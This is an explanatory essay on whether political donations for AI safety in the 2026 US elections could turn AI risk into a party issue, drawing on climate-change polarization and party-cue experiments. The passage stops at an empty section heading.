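# Could Political Spending on AI Safety Turn AI Risk into a Party Issue?

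## What does it mean for AI safety to become a party issue?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Donors who want stronger safeguards had put nearly $50 million into the 2026 US elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some people who care about AI safety worry that if most of this money helps Democrats, Republicans may come to see AI risk as a Democratic concern, as many of them came to see climate change. Safeguards would then depend on which party holds power.

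A donor with $10 million and no loyalty to either party might want to help elect members of Congress who would vote for binding rules on the most capable AI systems. The donor would need a list of such people. The journalist Anusha Mathur made something close to one in June 2026 for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, which sorted 256 members by their public statements and the bills they had proposed. Nearly 60 percent of the 134 Democrats were generally critical of AI, compared with fewer than 15 percent of the 118 Republicans. That is roughly 80 Democrats and at most 17 Republicans. If the donor gave the same amount to every critic, more than $8 million would go to Democrats.

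But "critical of AI" is a loose test. Mathur counted worries about privacy, for instance, and a member who worries about privacy may have no interest in catastrophes. A narrower count leans the same way but includes far fewer members. Roe (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, had AI models collect and score every member's statements, and found about 20 members who took AGI seriously (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Interest in AGI showed no party pattern. But of the eleven members Roe described as clearly or mostly worried about safety, eight were Democrats, two were Republicans and one was the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Roe calls the scores noisy, and with only eleven people, a few misreadings would change the picture. In November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, used a different rubric and counted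 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress whose statements take catastrophic risk seriously. The number of candidates on the donor's list therefore depends a good deal on how strict the donor's test is.

The donor could accept the tilt and fund Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But a safety law in the next two years still needs Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so NPR's reporters expected any AI law to require a compromise between the parties (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*). President Trump can also veto bills until January 2029.

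### Where the money can go

The donor also can't give the whole $10 million to candidates. Hard money, meaning donations made directly to a candidate's campaign, has a legal cap. An individual may give each candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, according to *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Giving the full amount to both major-party nominees in all 470 congressional races of 2026 would take only about $6.6 million, so most of a sum as large as $10 million goes elsewhere. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them; USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* traces the form to a 2010 court ruling. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do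 some political work without publishing its donors. In Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for campaigns and super PACs, explained that campaigns prefer hard money because the candidate decides how to spend it, whereas an outside group can make mistakes on the candidate's behalf.

Two rival networks use these vehicles. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, the Public First network favors AI safeguards and consists of three super PACs (one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both) and Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) whose only disclosed donor in early 2026 was the AI company Anthropic. The Leading the Future network favors light national rules that would override state AI laws (preemption), and it also has separate super PACs for each party. Its main funders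 are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman.

Public First has a Republican super PAC, but it still has to find Republicans to support. It looks for them with a questionnaire that asks candidates about transparency, protecting children, jobs, national security and whistleblowers, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. The super PAC has supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Roe had listed Ricketts as alert to AGI but concerned only about losing a race to China. More generally, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, says in *The Flood* that there may be no candidates at all for many of the positions that donors in San Francisco hold, so donors spend on the next-best candidate, who then has to scramble to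 pass a next-best idea.

### Four meanings of "partisan"

People who say that AI safety is becoming partisan may mean any of four things, and an issue can be partisan in one of these ways but not the others.

People who call AI safety a party issue may mean that party leaders take opposite positions. The standard way to measure this is to check whether most Democrats vote one way on AI bills and most Republicans the other. By that measure, AI hardly looks partisan. Mathur mentions a 99–1 vote and a 409–2 vote for the Take It Down Act, which bars people from publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. But leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and bills that would split the chamber often don't, so recorded votes probably understate the disagreement. Counting statements, as Mathur did, avoids that problem but creates another, because politicians care how they are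 labeled. When Mathur wrote to members to check their classifications, Democratic offices sent anxious messages, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its boss marked as very positive.

People may also mean that voters divide by party. The party gap in polls measures this division as the share of Democrats who support something minus the share of Republicans who do. In an Ipsos poll that Futurism reported, 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats wanted the government to ensure that AI outputs are accurate, a five-point gap with more support among Republicans. A single poll cannot show issue polarization, the widening of this gap over time, because that requires asking the same question at two dates.

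Pollsters measure issue trust by asking which party people trust more to handle AI. The answers can split sharply even when everyone wants the same policy. A Republican voter who would like the government to test powerful AI systems might still think Democrats are more likely to make that happen. Some safety donors fear such a split, while others fund groups that are working to bring it about. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes the Public First network, which holds that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue, from a populist faction that wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. It places Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers and teachers' unions, in the populist faction. The group's director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion on AI and that Democrats should boldly fill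 the gap.

In the last meaning, which people usually have in mind when they bring up climate change, a position becomes part of what it means to be a Republican or a Democrat, and holding the other one looks like disloyalty. The way to measure this is to look for hostility, for example in whether people think worse of someone who holds the other side's position, or in how a party treats its own dissenters. Poll questions about policy don't capture it. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer, protests against data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets disavowed the group and that critics accused it of being a front for the left. This is only a hint of such hostility, because the quarrel was about data centers, and partly about who was really behind the protests.

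That example raises a difficulty for all four measures because "AI" covers several issues. Axios reported that New York's Democratic governor and a progressive state senator disagreed over how long to halt data center construction, and that libertarians sided with progressives on surveillance. It advised readers not to expect clean party platforms before the election. A party gap on data centers is weak evidence about the gap on catastrophic risk, and vice versa.

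For a donor who wants a law, opposition among leaders is the immediate obstacle. Party identity is probably the worst of the four, because a politician who wants to change position has to go against the feelings of their own voters. If voters trust one party more on AI safety, that may do little harm by itself, and it could even help if it makes the other party want to catch up.

### From donations to party lines

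The worry about money also needs a mechanism. Spelled out, it is a chain of four claims:

1. AI safety money concentrates on one party.
2. Politicians and the media notice, and label AI safety as that party's cause.
3. Politicians in the other party move away from it.
4. Their voters follow them.

Leicht gives a compact version of the first three claims, warning that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" will galvanise opponents. The full argument requires all four claims to hold, which is less likely than it may seem. If, for illustration, each claim had a 70 percent chance of holding given that the ones before it did, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. There are also specific reasons to doubt each claim.

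Political donations over AI risk need not go mostly to one party. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community (a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good), told Curi he had donated to both Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risk seriously. Other donors told Curi that party was not their main motive. Citation Needed's *Spending by AI PACs* points out that money spent against a Democrat in a primary may be meant to help another Democrat, so totals for and against each party can mislead about whether the spending favors one of them.

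Whether anyone notices depends partly on the legal form of the gift. Campaigns report the names and employers of donors who give more than $200 in total, which is how Transformer could show that the top two recipients of Anthropic employees' hard money were both Democrats, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California. Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Voters may also come to associate the money with the AI industry rather than with a party. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic's giving with that of OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, as one industry buying influence. A voter who accepts that account would conclude that AI companies are trying to buy elections, not that AI safety belongs to Democrats. Bores's opponents similarly used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.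 However, Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". In that case the leaders of one party are applying the label, though so far it names a movement and not the Democratic Party.

The claim that the other party's politicians will move away draws the sharpest dissent. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that a partisan who takes up a popular position looks better for it, and the position looks no worse. Its examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis, both under fierce partisan criticism, and the right-wing commentators who agreed with Sanders in opposing Flock's surveillance cameras. The post adds that groups will seldom refuse money just because the funder also supports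 the other side, except perhaps when the funder is as famously partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. Strong safeguards do poll well, which gives the argument some support. But the examples are a few chosen cases, and the two retreats involved policies whose effects people could already feel. Catastrophic AI risk is mostly a forecast, and voters may rely more on their party's judgment there. Politicians can also avoid the issue instead of embracing or opposing it. Leicht reports that congressional leaders, having watched AI money take over whole races, have been encouraging members to take no stand on AI.

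Voters have not followed their politicians on data centers. Mathur found that Republicans in Congress are largely keen to build AI infrastructure, while most Republican voters, like most Democratic voters, oppose data centers near them. People can form a view of a nearby building site without a party cue (a signal of where their party stands), but it is much harder to do so for the risk that a future AI system escapes control.

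Parties can also move first, with donors following. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's early choice to leave AI mostly alone had set Congress back. Trump made that choice in early 2025, about a year before Public First launched its first ad, which supported bills by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. By the time the ad launched in February 2026, a growing number of Democrats were already making AI regulation central to their campaigns, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026). Progressive Change Institute's *How Dems Ran 2026* found that all 13 Democrats who won competitive Senate races that November had called for reining in or regulating Big Tech and AI companies, though the institute is an advocacy group and did not do the same count for Republicans. On this reading, the donor with $10 million finds mostly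 Democrats on the list because Republican leaders had already left it.

Magaziner is a Democrat explaining what Republicans did, so his account is not neutral. The two directions of causation can also reinforce each other. A party can move for its own reasons and attract donors, whose gifts then make it harder for the opposing party to return to the issue. A tally of who received the money would look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires dates that show which came first and a comparison of Republicans who saw safety money help their opponents with Republicans who did not.

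## How did climate change come to divide the parties, and what part did money play?

In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun, and 47 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats said yes. By March 2008 the figures were 41 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, as the sociologist Riley Dunlap reported in *Climate-Change Views*. The gap had grown from 1 point to 35 in eleven years, on a question of fact rather than policy.

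The gap between the parties has grown since. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) covers responses to Gallup's questions through 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* has the figures for March 2026. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Answer | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have already begun | 12 | 34 | 34 | 54 |
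| Human activity is the main cause | 17 | 32 | 41 | 62 |
| The news exaggerates how serious it is | 21 | 42 | 47 | 68 |
| It will seriously threaten my way of life | 13 | 23 | 33 | 56 |

Republicans agree more often with the statement in the third row, and Democrats agree more often with the others. The sources differ by a few points for the early years (Dunlap and colleagues put the 1997 gap at 4 points, with Democrats ahead), but the trend is the same.

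According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for global warming fell from 52 to 28 percent between 2001 and 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 72 to 90 percent. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys in which the gap widened over the last decade because more Democrats blamed human activity. The share of Republicans who did was about a fifth in both 2016 and 2026. The two pollsters' results probably differ because of question wording. Pew lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming, or that they aren't sure, and about four in ten Republicans chose one of those answers in 2026.

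The parties still aren't completely divided on the issue. Kennedy and Pula found that 54 percent of Republicans want the US to take part in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48 percent say the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

### Congress split first

Politicians began to divide over the environment long before their voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) tracks these scores by party from 1969 to 2016. At the start, most members had mixed records. Democrats scored somewhat higher on average, but many southern and western Democrats voted against the League's positions, and quite a few northeastern Republicans voted for them.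 The gap then widened gradually over more than four decades. In 2017, Republican senators averaged 1 and Democratic senators averaged 93, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

Part of this might only reflect which places each party represents, since Republicans replaced conservative Democrats across the South. Karol tested that idea on states with one senator from each party. Although the two senators answer to the same voters, their scores drifted about as far apart as the two parties' scores in the Senate as a whole. In 2025, Wisconsin's Democratic senator, Tammy Baldwin, scored 97 percent and its Republican senator, Ron Johnson, scored 0, according to Wisconsin Conservation Voters.

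Recent scores probably overstate the split on the environment itself, because the League of Conservation Voters chooses which votes to count. The 2025 scorecard gave 118 Democrats a perfect score (Cama, 2026, *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*), but it also counted votes on a voter registration bill and the confirmation of Trump's nominees (League of Conservation Voters, 2026, *LCV’s 2025 National Environmental Scorecard Highlights Congressional Republicans’ Efforts*). A Republican who always votes with the party will score near zero, whatever their views on clean air.

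Individual votes followed a similar course. The 1990 Clean Air Act passed with over 400 votes in the House and 88 in the Senate, as the League's former president Gene Karpinski recalled in a *New York Times* interview excerpted in hatrack's *Former LCV Head* (2025). In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, telling President Clinton not to sign any climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Both parties thus opposed the terms of what became the Kyoto Protocol. In June 2009 the House passed Waxman–Markey, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, got no Republican votes.

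### Industry money

Fossil fuel companies had the most to lose from limits on emissions, and many sociologists hold them responsible for the divide. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, looked for evidence of this and published the results in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016). Farrell listed 164 organizations that had campaigned against the scientific view of climate change and gathered everything they had written about it between 1993 and 2013. The collection contained 40,785 texts (World Economic Forum, 2015) and more than 39 million words (Common Dreams, 2015). Farrell used a program to sort the texts into themes, then compared groups with corporate backing, notably from ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations, with groups that had none. Some themes became more dominant among the funded groups, such as the idea that the climate moves in natural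 cycles.

The funded groups wrote differently, but it is less clear that the money caused this, since a company may prefer to fund a group that already writes what the company likes. Farrell also didn't measure whether the groups' output changed readers' minds.

The sums are also hard to measure. In a 2014 study, Robert Brulle, another sociologist, found that 91 such organizations had a combined income of a little over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. But most of them also worked on taxes, health care and much else, and Brulle could not separate out their spending on climate. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* later matched his funding data to the claims that think tanks made, but gaps in the data left only 14 observations. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* reports that the Koch brothers gave at least $48 million to groups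 that deny global warming.

The campaign at least started early enough to be a cause. Of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that promoted skepticism about environmental problems, 130 had ties to conservative think tanks, according to *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*.

Industry donations to candidates explain the split less well. In 1990 the oil and gas industry and the coal industry leaned only modestly Republican, giving the party 62 and 59 percent of their donations, Karol found. Both industries have since moved overwhelmingly to the Republicans, but the parties in Congress had been separating since the late 1970s, so some of this money followed the split. In a speech that Senator Whitehouse's office (2025) published, the Rhode Island Democrat blamed the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to unlimited outside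 spending, for ending bipartisan climate legislation. He may be right about the last few Republicans in Congress who were willing to work on such legislation, but the decision can't explain how the gap among voters opened, because that gap was already about 35 points wide in 2008.

The fight over the 2009 climate bill is probably the strongest evidence that money influenced voters. According to Dunlap and colleagues, the Koch-funded Americans for Prosperity and similar groups turned the anger of the Tea Party protests against the bill. The share of Republicans who said that warming had begun fell from 42 percent in March 2008 to 29 percent in March 2010. But the country was also in a deep recession, and the share of Democrats who said so fell too, from 76 to 70 percent.

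### Signals from politicians

*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that few people can check climate science for themselves, so many rely on politicians they trust. People may also move away from the views of politicians they dislike. Merkley and Stecula looked for this second effect in *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. They also used software to track what each party's politicians said about climate in the news. Skepticism moved with these messages, including among Republicans, and the link was clearest for messages from Democrats.

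In an earlier paper, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), the same two political scientists examined some 8,000 news stories and found that Democrats spoke about climate more often and more consistently than Republicans. A Republican who followed the news in those years would have heard about global warming largely from Democrats. This finding ought to worry AI safety donors most, because it suggests that one party's enthusiasm can turn the other party's voters against a cause even if their own leaders say little about it.

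This isn't proof, though, partly because fourteen years of quarterly data give only 56 data points. Democratic politicians also talk most about climate when a bill or treaty is pending, which is when industry groups have most reason to campaign, so the two influences are hard to separate. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a text analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that the climate agenda there shifted with news stories and outside events, which may also have affected voters directly. To check causation further, Merkley and Stecula ran a survey experiment with 3,000 people, and they conclude that cues from the opposing party matter.

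A comparison with evolution gives some independent support. Conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both evolution and human-caused warming, although scientists agree on both. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news made no difference to conservatives' doubts about evolution but was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change. If a general distrust of science explained both doubts, following the news would be expected to make about the same difference to each. The paper also compared different periods and countries, and found that opinion on global warming depended strongly on how common ideological cues were.

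The gap between the parties is also wider among more educated people. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, used ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that Democrats with more education were more likely to believe in climate science, while among Republicans this link was weaker or even reversed. When asked whether warming had begun, Democrats and Republicans without a college degree were 15 points apart, while graduates were 30 points apart, according to Dunlap and colleagues' figures for 2001 to 2008. Graduates tend to follow politics more closely, so they have more chances to learn which answer goes with their party.

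Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle, in *Elite Cues, Media Coverage, and Public Concern* (2017), also gave politicians a large role. They modeled how several causes affected one another between 2001 and 2013, and found that politicians' signals shaped news coverage, which shaped public concern. But they were explaining how worried the country was as a whole, not how far apart the parties were.

A signal from their own party doesn't always change voters' minds either. In 2008 the Republicans nominated John McCain, who had proposed laws to cut carbon emissions, and Dunlap wondered whether the party's voters would move toward their nominee. The fall from 42 to 29 percent over the next two years suggests they didn't. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh had been attacking the evidence for global warming since the 1990s, and one candidate was probably not enough to outweigh them.

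### Taxes and regulation

The usual remedies for climate change are taxes, caps and rules, which conservatives tend to dislike whatever the purpose. Some may doubt the problem because they dislike the solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) by giving Republicans the same statement about future warming with different remedies attached. When the remedy relied on the free market, 55 percent accepted the statement, compared with 22 percent when it relied on regulation.

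Still, conservatives disliked regulation before the parties split, when Richard Nixon signed the Endangered Species Act and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency. Conservatives in other countries also dislike regulation, yet Karol calls the Republicans an outlier among conservative parties worldwide. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* makes the same comparison and adds comparisons with other issues and with America's past.

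Jeffrey Heninger, who did that research for AI Impacts, blames individual choices. According to the summary in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought out Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with the Republicans. This explanation understandably appeals to people in AI safety, since it implies that better choices would avoid the same result. But *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* found critical flaws in Heninger's report and said that an academic conference should reject it. Karol also gives a reason that has little to do with tactics. Environmentalists wanted things that business and farm lobbies opposed, and those lobbies had long had ties to the Republicans, so it was easier for Democrats to support what environmentalists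 wanted.

These explanations mostly fit together. The proposed remedies for climate change gave industry a motive to lobby and conservatives a reason to listen. Politicians and commentators could then carry the message to people who don't read think tank reports. The best evidence on why voters changed their views concerns cues from politicians. It doesn't explain why politicians changed their own positions, and lobbying and the remedies seem to matter more there.

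### Money on the climate side

Tom Steyer, a hedge fund billionaire, is the obvious precedent for a donor who spends heavily to support one party because of one issue. His group NextGen Climate backed the Democrats in seven races for Senate or governor in 2014, and three of them won. Steyer put in about $74 million that year. Karol notes that the group spent independently of the candidates and was very active again in 2016.

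The money came after the gap had opened. In March 2014, eight months before Steyer's first big election, the parties were already 40 points apart on whether warming had begun, according to the Gallup series that Dunlap and colleagues use. That gap was 41 points a year later and 34 points the year after that. The gap on whether humans are the main cause went from 41 points to 39 and back to 41. Each poll probably included only about 300 people from each party, so the margin of error on each gap is around seven points. That could hide a modest effect from the spending, but probably not a large one.

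Environmental groups already gave overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates by the early 1990s, well before Steyer, according to Karol, and the League of Conservation Voters has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since 1980. This one-sided giving came before the partisan gap among voters, though not before the one in Congress. It may have helped push Republicans away, but Karol's data can't show whether it did, because they only record where donations went.

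Some environmental money went to Republicans while the gap was opening. In 2002 the League of Conservation Voters named Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican with a lifetime score of 81 percent, its first "Environmental Champion" of the election. When Karpinski took over the League about four years later, roughly 20 percent of its federal endorsements went to Republicans. In 2024 none did, according to hatrack. The League invested a record $120 million in that year's elections, according to its *LCV President Gene Karpinski to Step Down Next Year* (2024). Karpinski says that the oil, gas and coal industries had captured the Republican Party, and that there used to be many more Republicans worth endorsing. He is a partisan, but the dates support his account. The gap had opened while a fifth of the endorsements still went to Republicans, so giving the other party a minority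 share was not enough to prevent it.

Republicans who supported action on climate risked losing their own voters' support. Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had proposed a carbon tax, lost the 2010 Republican primary by about 71 to 29 percent. Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, so climate wasn't the only complaint against him. Of the eight Republicans who had voted for Waxman–Markey, Mike Castle of Delaware lost a Senate primary in 2010, while Mark Kirk of Illinois disowned the vote and won a Senate seat that year.

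Inglis later argued that conservatives would listen if people talked about "greater independence, more mobility and more freedom", a view that Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016) mocks. Dozens of studies have tested messages of this kind, but Dunlap and colleagues report that the effects were modest at best and that some messages made Republicans less concerned about climate change.

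Jay Faison, a North Carolina businessman, tried money instead, pledging $175 million in 2015 to promote clean energy among conservatives, mainly through a group called ClearPath. He then funded Republican candidates as well. Republican voters did not become more worried about climate change. According to Gallup, the share who worry a great deal about it averaged 15 percent between 2009 and 2016 and 11 percent since then, with a record low of 6 percent in 2026. But in 2020 Congress passed a bipartisan energy research law that ClearPath had pushed for, with money for nuclear power and carbon capture. A donor who wants a particular law may not need to change what a party's voters believe, as long as the law doesn't require those voters or their industries to give anything up.

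### How far the comparison with AI goes

The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that climate campaigners had the most universal message possible but still lost Republicans because their remedies threatened specific industries and resembled what the left already wanted. It recommends cultivating champions in both parties and keeping quiet about unrelated causes. One reader replied that the left has been right about AI all along and that safety advocates were wrong to decline to ally with it.

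AI risk does resemble climate change in some ways. The strongest proposals for AI safety involve regulation and treaties, as climate policy does. Most people can't judge the technical claims, and the worst harms are still forecasts, as much of the harm from warming was in 1997.

The industries affected by climate policy and AI policy are less alike. Fossil fuel jobs are concentrated in particular places, and those places changed parties. By Karol's calculation, energy and mining employed 0.40 percent of people in Democrats' districts and 0.27 percent in Republicans' in 1971–72. By 2015–16 the shares were 0.24 and 0.74 percent. Leading AI companies have their headquarters around San Francisco, in some of the most Democratic districts in the country, so local jobs give Republicans little reason to protect them. Data centers could change that as they spread. The costs to voters would also differ,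 because a cap on carbon raises the price of gasoline and heating, whereas few voters would notice a rule that made a handful of companies test their most capable models.

The AI industry is also divided over regulation, while oil and coal companies mostly were not. People and companies in the industry fund both rival networks, Public First and Leading the Future, and each network supports candidates in both parties. That makes industry money less likely to push Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions, as energy money came to do. But it could still happen, since coal and oil companies also gave substantial sums to both parties in 1990.

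Harms from AI may be easier to see than those from climate change. Already, 46 percent of Americans worry a great deal about AI data centers' effect on the environment, about the same as the 44 percent who worry a great deal about climate change, according to UPI (2026). But experiencing harm may not change people's views much. Dunlap and colleagues report that studies of people who lived through droughts, floods or heat waves find small and inconsistent effects on their climate views, and that local warming sways strong partisans least. Weather is unusually ambiguous evidence, since there have always been heat waves. A cyberattack that investigators traced to an AI system would be harder to dismiss, though partisans could still argue about whom to blame.

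The parties in Congress took more than four decades to divide fully over the environment, and voters took about a decade to divide over global warming. Public First has been advertising for less than a year, so if AI follows the same timetable, any effect on voters has barely begun. But voters are more firmly sorted into parties now than they were in 1997, and they may respond faster to cues about AI. There is some advantage in legislating before AI becomes a party issue. The Clean Air Act amendments that both parties passed in 1990 are still law, although the Trump administration has weakened some of the rules on power plants. The clean energy credits that Democrats passed alone in 2022 lasted three years before Republicans rolled them back, as Cama notes.

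## Do voters judge a policy by who supports or funds it?

Opinion on climate change moved with politicians' statements, but something else, such as an industry campaign, could have moved both. Researchers can avoid this problem with experiments in which they describe the same policy to everyone but randomly choose which party each person is told supports it. If opinions of the policy then differ between the groups, the party named is the likely reason.

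Most people know little about most policies. If a pollster asked them about mandatory tests for advanced AI models, few would study the question before answering. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* calls people "cognitive misers", who collect only as much information as they think a decision needs. Learning which party supports a policy takes very little effort. A Republican who trusts Republican politicians to share their values can treat those politicians' support as a reasonable sign that a law is good, and Democrats' support as a sign that it isn't.

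Dislike of a party or politician can also turn people against a policy, for reasons that have little to do with information. Bob Inglis, the Republican who later proposed a carbon tax, dismissed climate change in the 1990s without looking into the science. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) quotes him as later saying, "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it." If people mostly follow their own side, AI safety donors need Republican leaders to speak up for safeguards. If people mostly react against the other side, it may matter more that famous Democrats don't become the best-known supporters of the cause.

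### Party labels

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave students who felt strongly about welfare a made-up newspaper report on a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan as generous as any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus housing subsidies and college tuition. Others read about one as strict as any, with $250 a month and an 18-month lifetime limit. Cohen told half the students that 95 percent of House Democrats supported the plan, and the other half that 95 percent of House Republicans did.

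Cohen analyzed the answers of 72 students, who rated the plan from 1 to 7. Liberals gave it 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Democrats did. Whether the plan was generous or strict had no significant effect on either group's loyalty to its party's plan. When asked what had shaped their opinions, the students rated the details of the plan far above the views of the typical Democrat or Republican. Students could judge the details, since liberals who saw no party label in a second experiment preferred the generous plan.

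Cohen's reports also quoted politicians from both parties, so the politicians' arguments may have partly influenced the ratings. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen removed the quotes and told some participants only that Democrats opposed the generous plan. They rated the plan 4.07 on average, compared with 5.20 among those who saw no label, so the label affected ratings even without the quotes.

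In the first experiment, each party was also more persuasive when it took a surprising position, which Cohen hadn't predicted. When Republicans supported the plans, students rated the generous one at 4.94 and the strict one at 3.70, whatever their own ideology. Similarly, a Republican proposing strict rules for AI companies might persuade more people than a Democrat proposing the same rules, though an unpredicted result from 72 students is weak evidence.

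Studies with more people have found smaller effects. In the *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011), John Bullock converted the results of earlier experiments to comparable percentages, counting a move of one step on a five-step scale as 25 percent. Reversing the party labels shifted the answers of Cohen's students by 25 to 43 percent. In his own experiments, Bullock gave thousands of adults a long news article about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Reversing the labels shifted their opinions by 9 to 11 percent, while changing the policy from an expansion to a cut shifted them by 21 to 28 percent. So when people had plenty of detail, the policy mattered more than twice as much as the label.

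In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues told some members of a national panel that House Democrats had proposed a policy to put a price on carbon and that Republicans opposed it, and told others the reverse. On a scale from −3 to +3, Democrats' support averaged 1.45 when their own party proposed the policy and 0.85 when Republicans did. Republicans' support averaged 0.67 for their own party's policy and −0.07 for the Democrats'. The proposing party also affected whether people said they would email their representative in support of the policy. Among Democrats, 43 percent were willing to do so when their own party proposed it and 30 percent when Republicans did. Among Republicans, the figures were 30 percent for their own party's policy and 22 percent for the Democrats'.

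Half of the panel read about a cap-and-trade system, which Democrats have long supported, and half about a carbon tax with offsetting tax cuts, which some conservatives prefer. The label mattered about equally for both policies, and the conservative design appealed no more to Republicans than to Democrats. This seems to conflict with the solution aversion experiment, in which a free-market remedy made Republicans much more willing to accept a statement about warming. But that experiment measured belief in the problem rather than support for a policy.

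Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is perhaps a closer match to AI, since few people have thought much about either. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* compared messengers from people's own party with those from the other party. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted their own party's messenger more by 1.03 points and Democrats by 1.26, but their support for geoengineering rose by only about 0.4 points.

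| Experiment | Policy | Participants | Shift when the party label changed, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Welfare | 28 to 79 students per study | 25–43% |
| Bullock | Medicaid | 2,473 and 3,713 adults | 9–11% |
| Van Boven and colleagues | Carbon pricing | 891 Democrats and Republicans | 10–12% |
| *Partisanship overcomes framing* | Solar geoengineering | Democrats and Republicans | 4% |

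The lower figures are probably a better guide for AI, because Cohen tested very few students and chose ones with strong political views. A shift of 10 percent is enough to matter in a close contest, but it doesn't turn firm supporters into opponents. The Republicans in the carbon experiment went from mild support to roughly neutral.

People expected much more hostility than that. On average, the panel guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic carbon policy at −0.82, when the real figure was −0.07. They also overestimated Democrats' hostility to Republican policies. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that such guesses widen the divide, because people adjust their own views to match what they think their side believes. If politicians make the same mistake, a Republican senator could overestimate how angry Republican voters would be about a vote for a Democratic AI bill.

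### Attraction and repulsion

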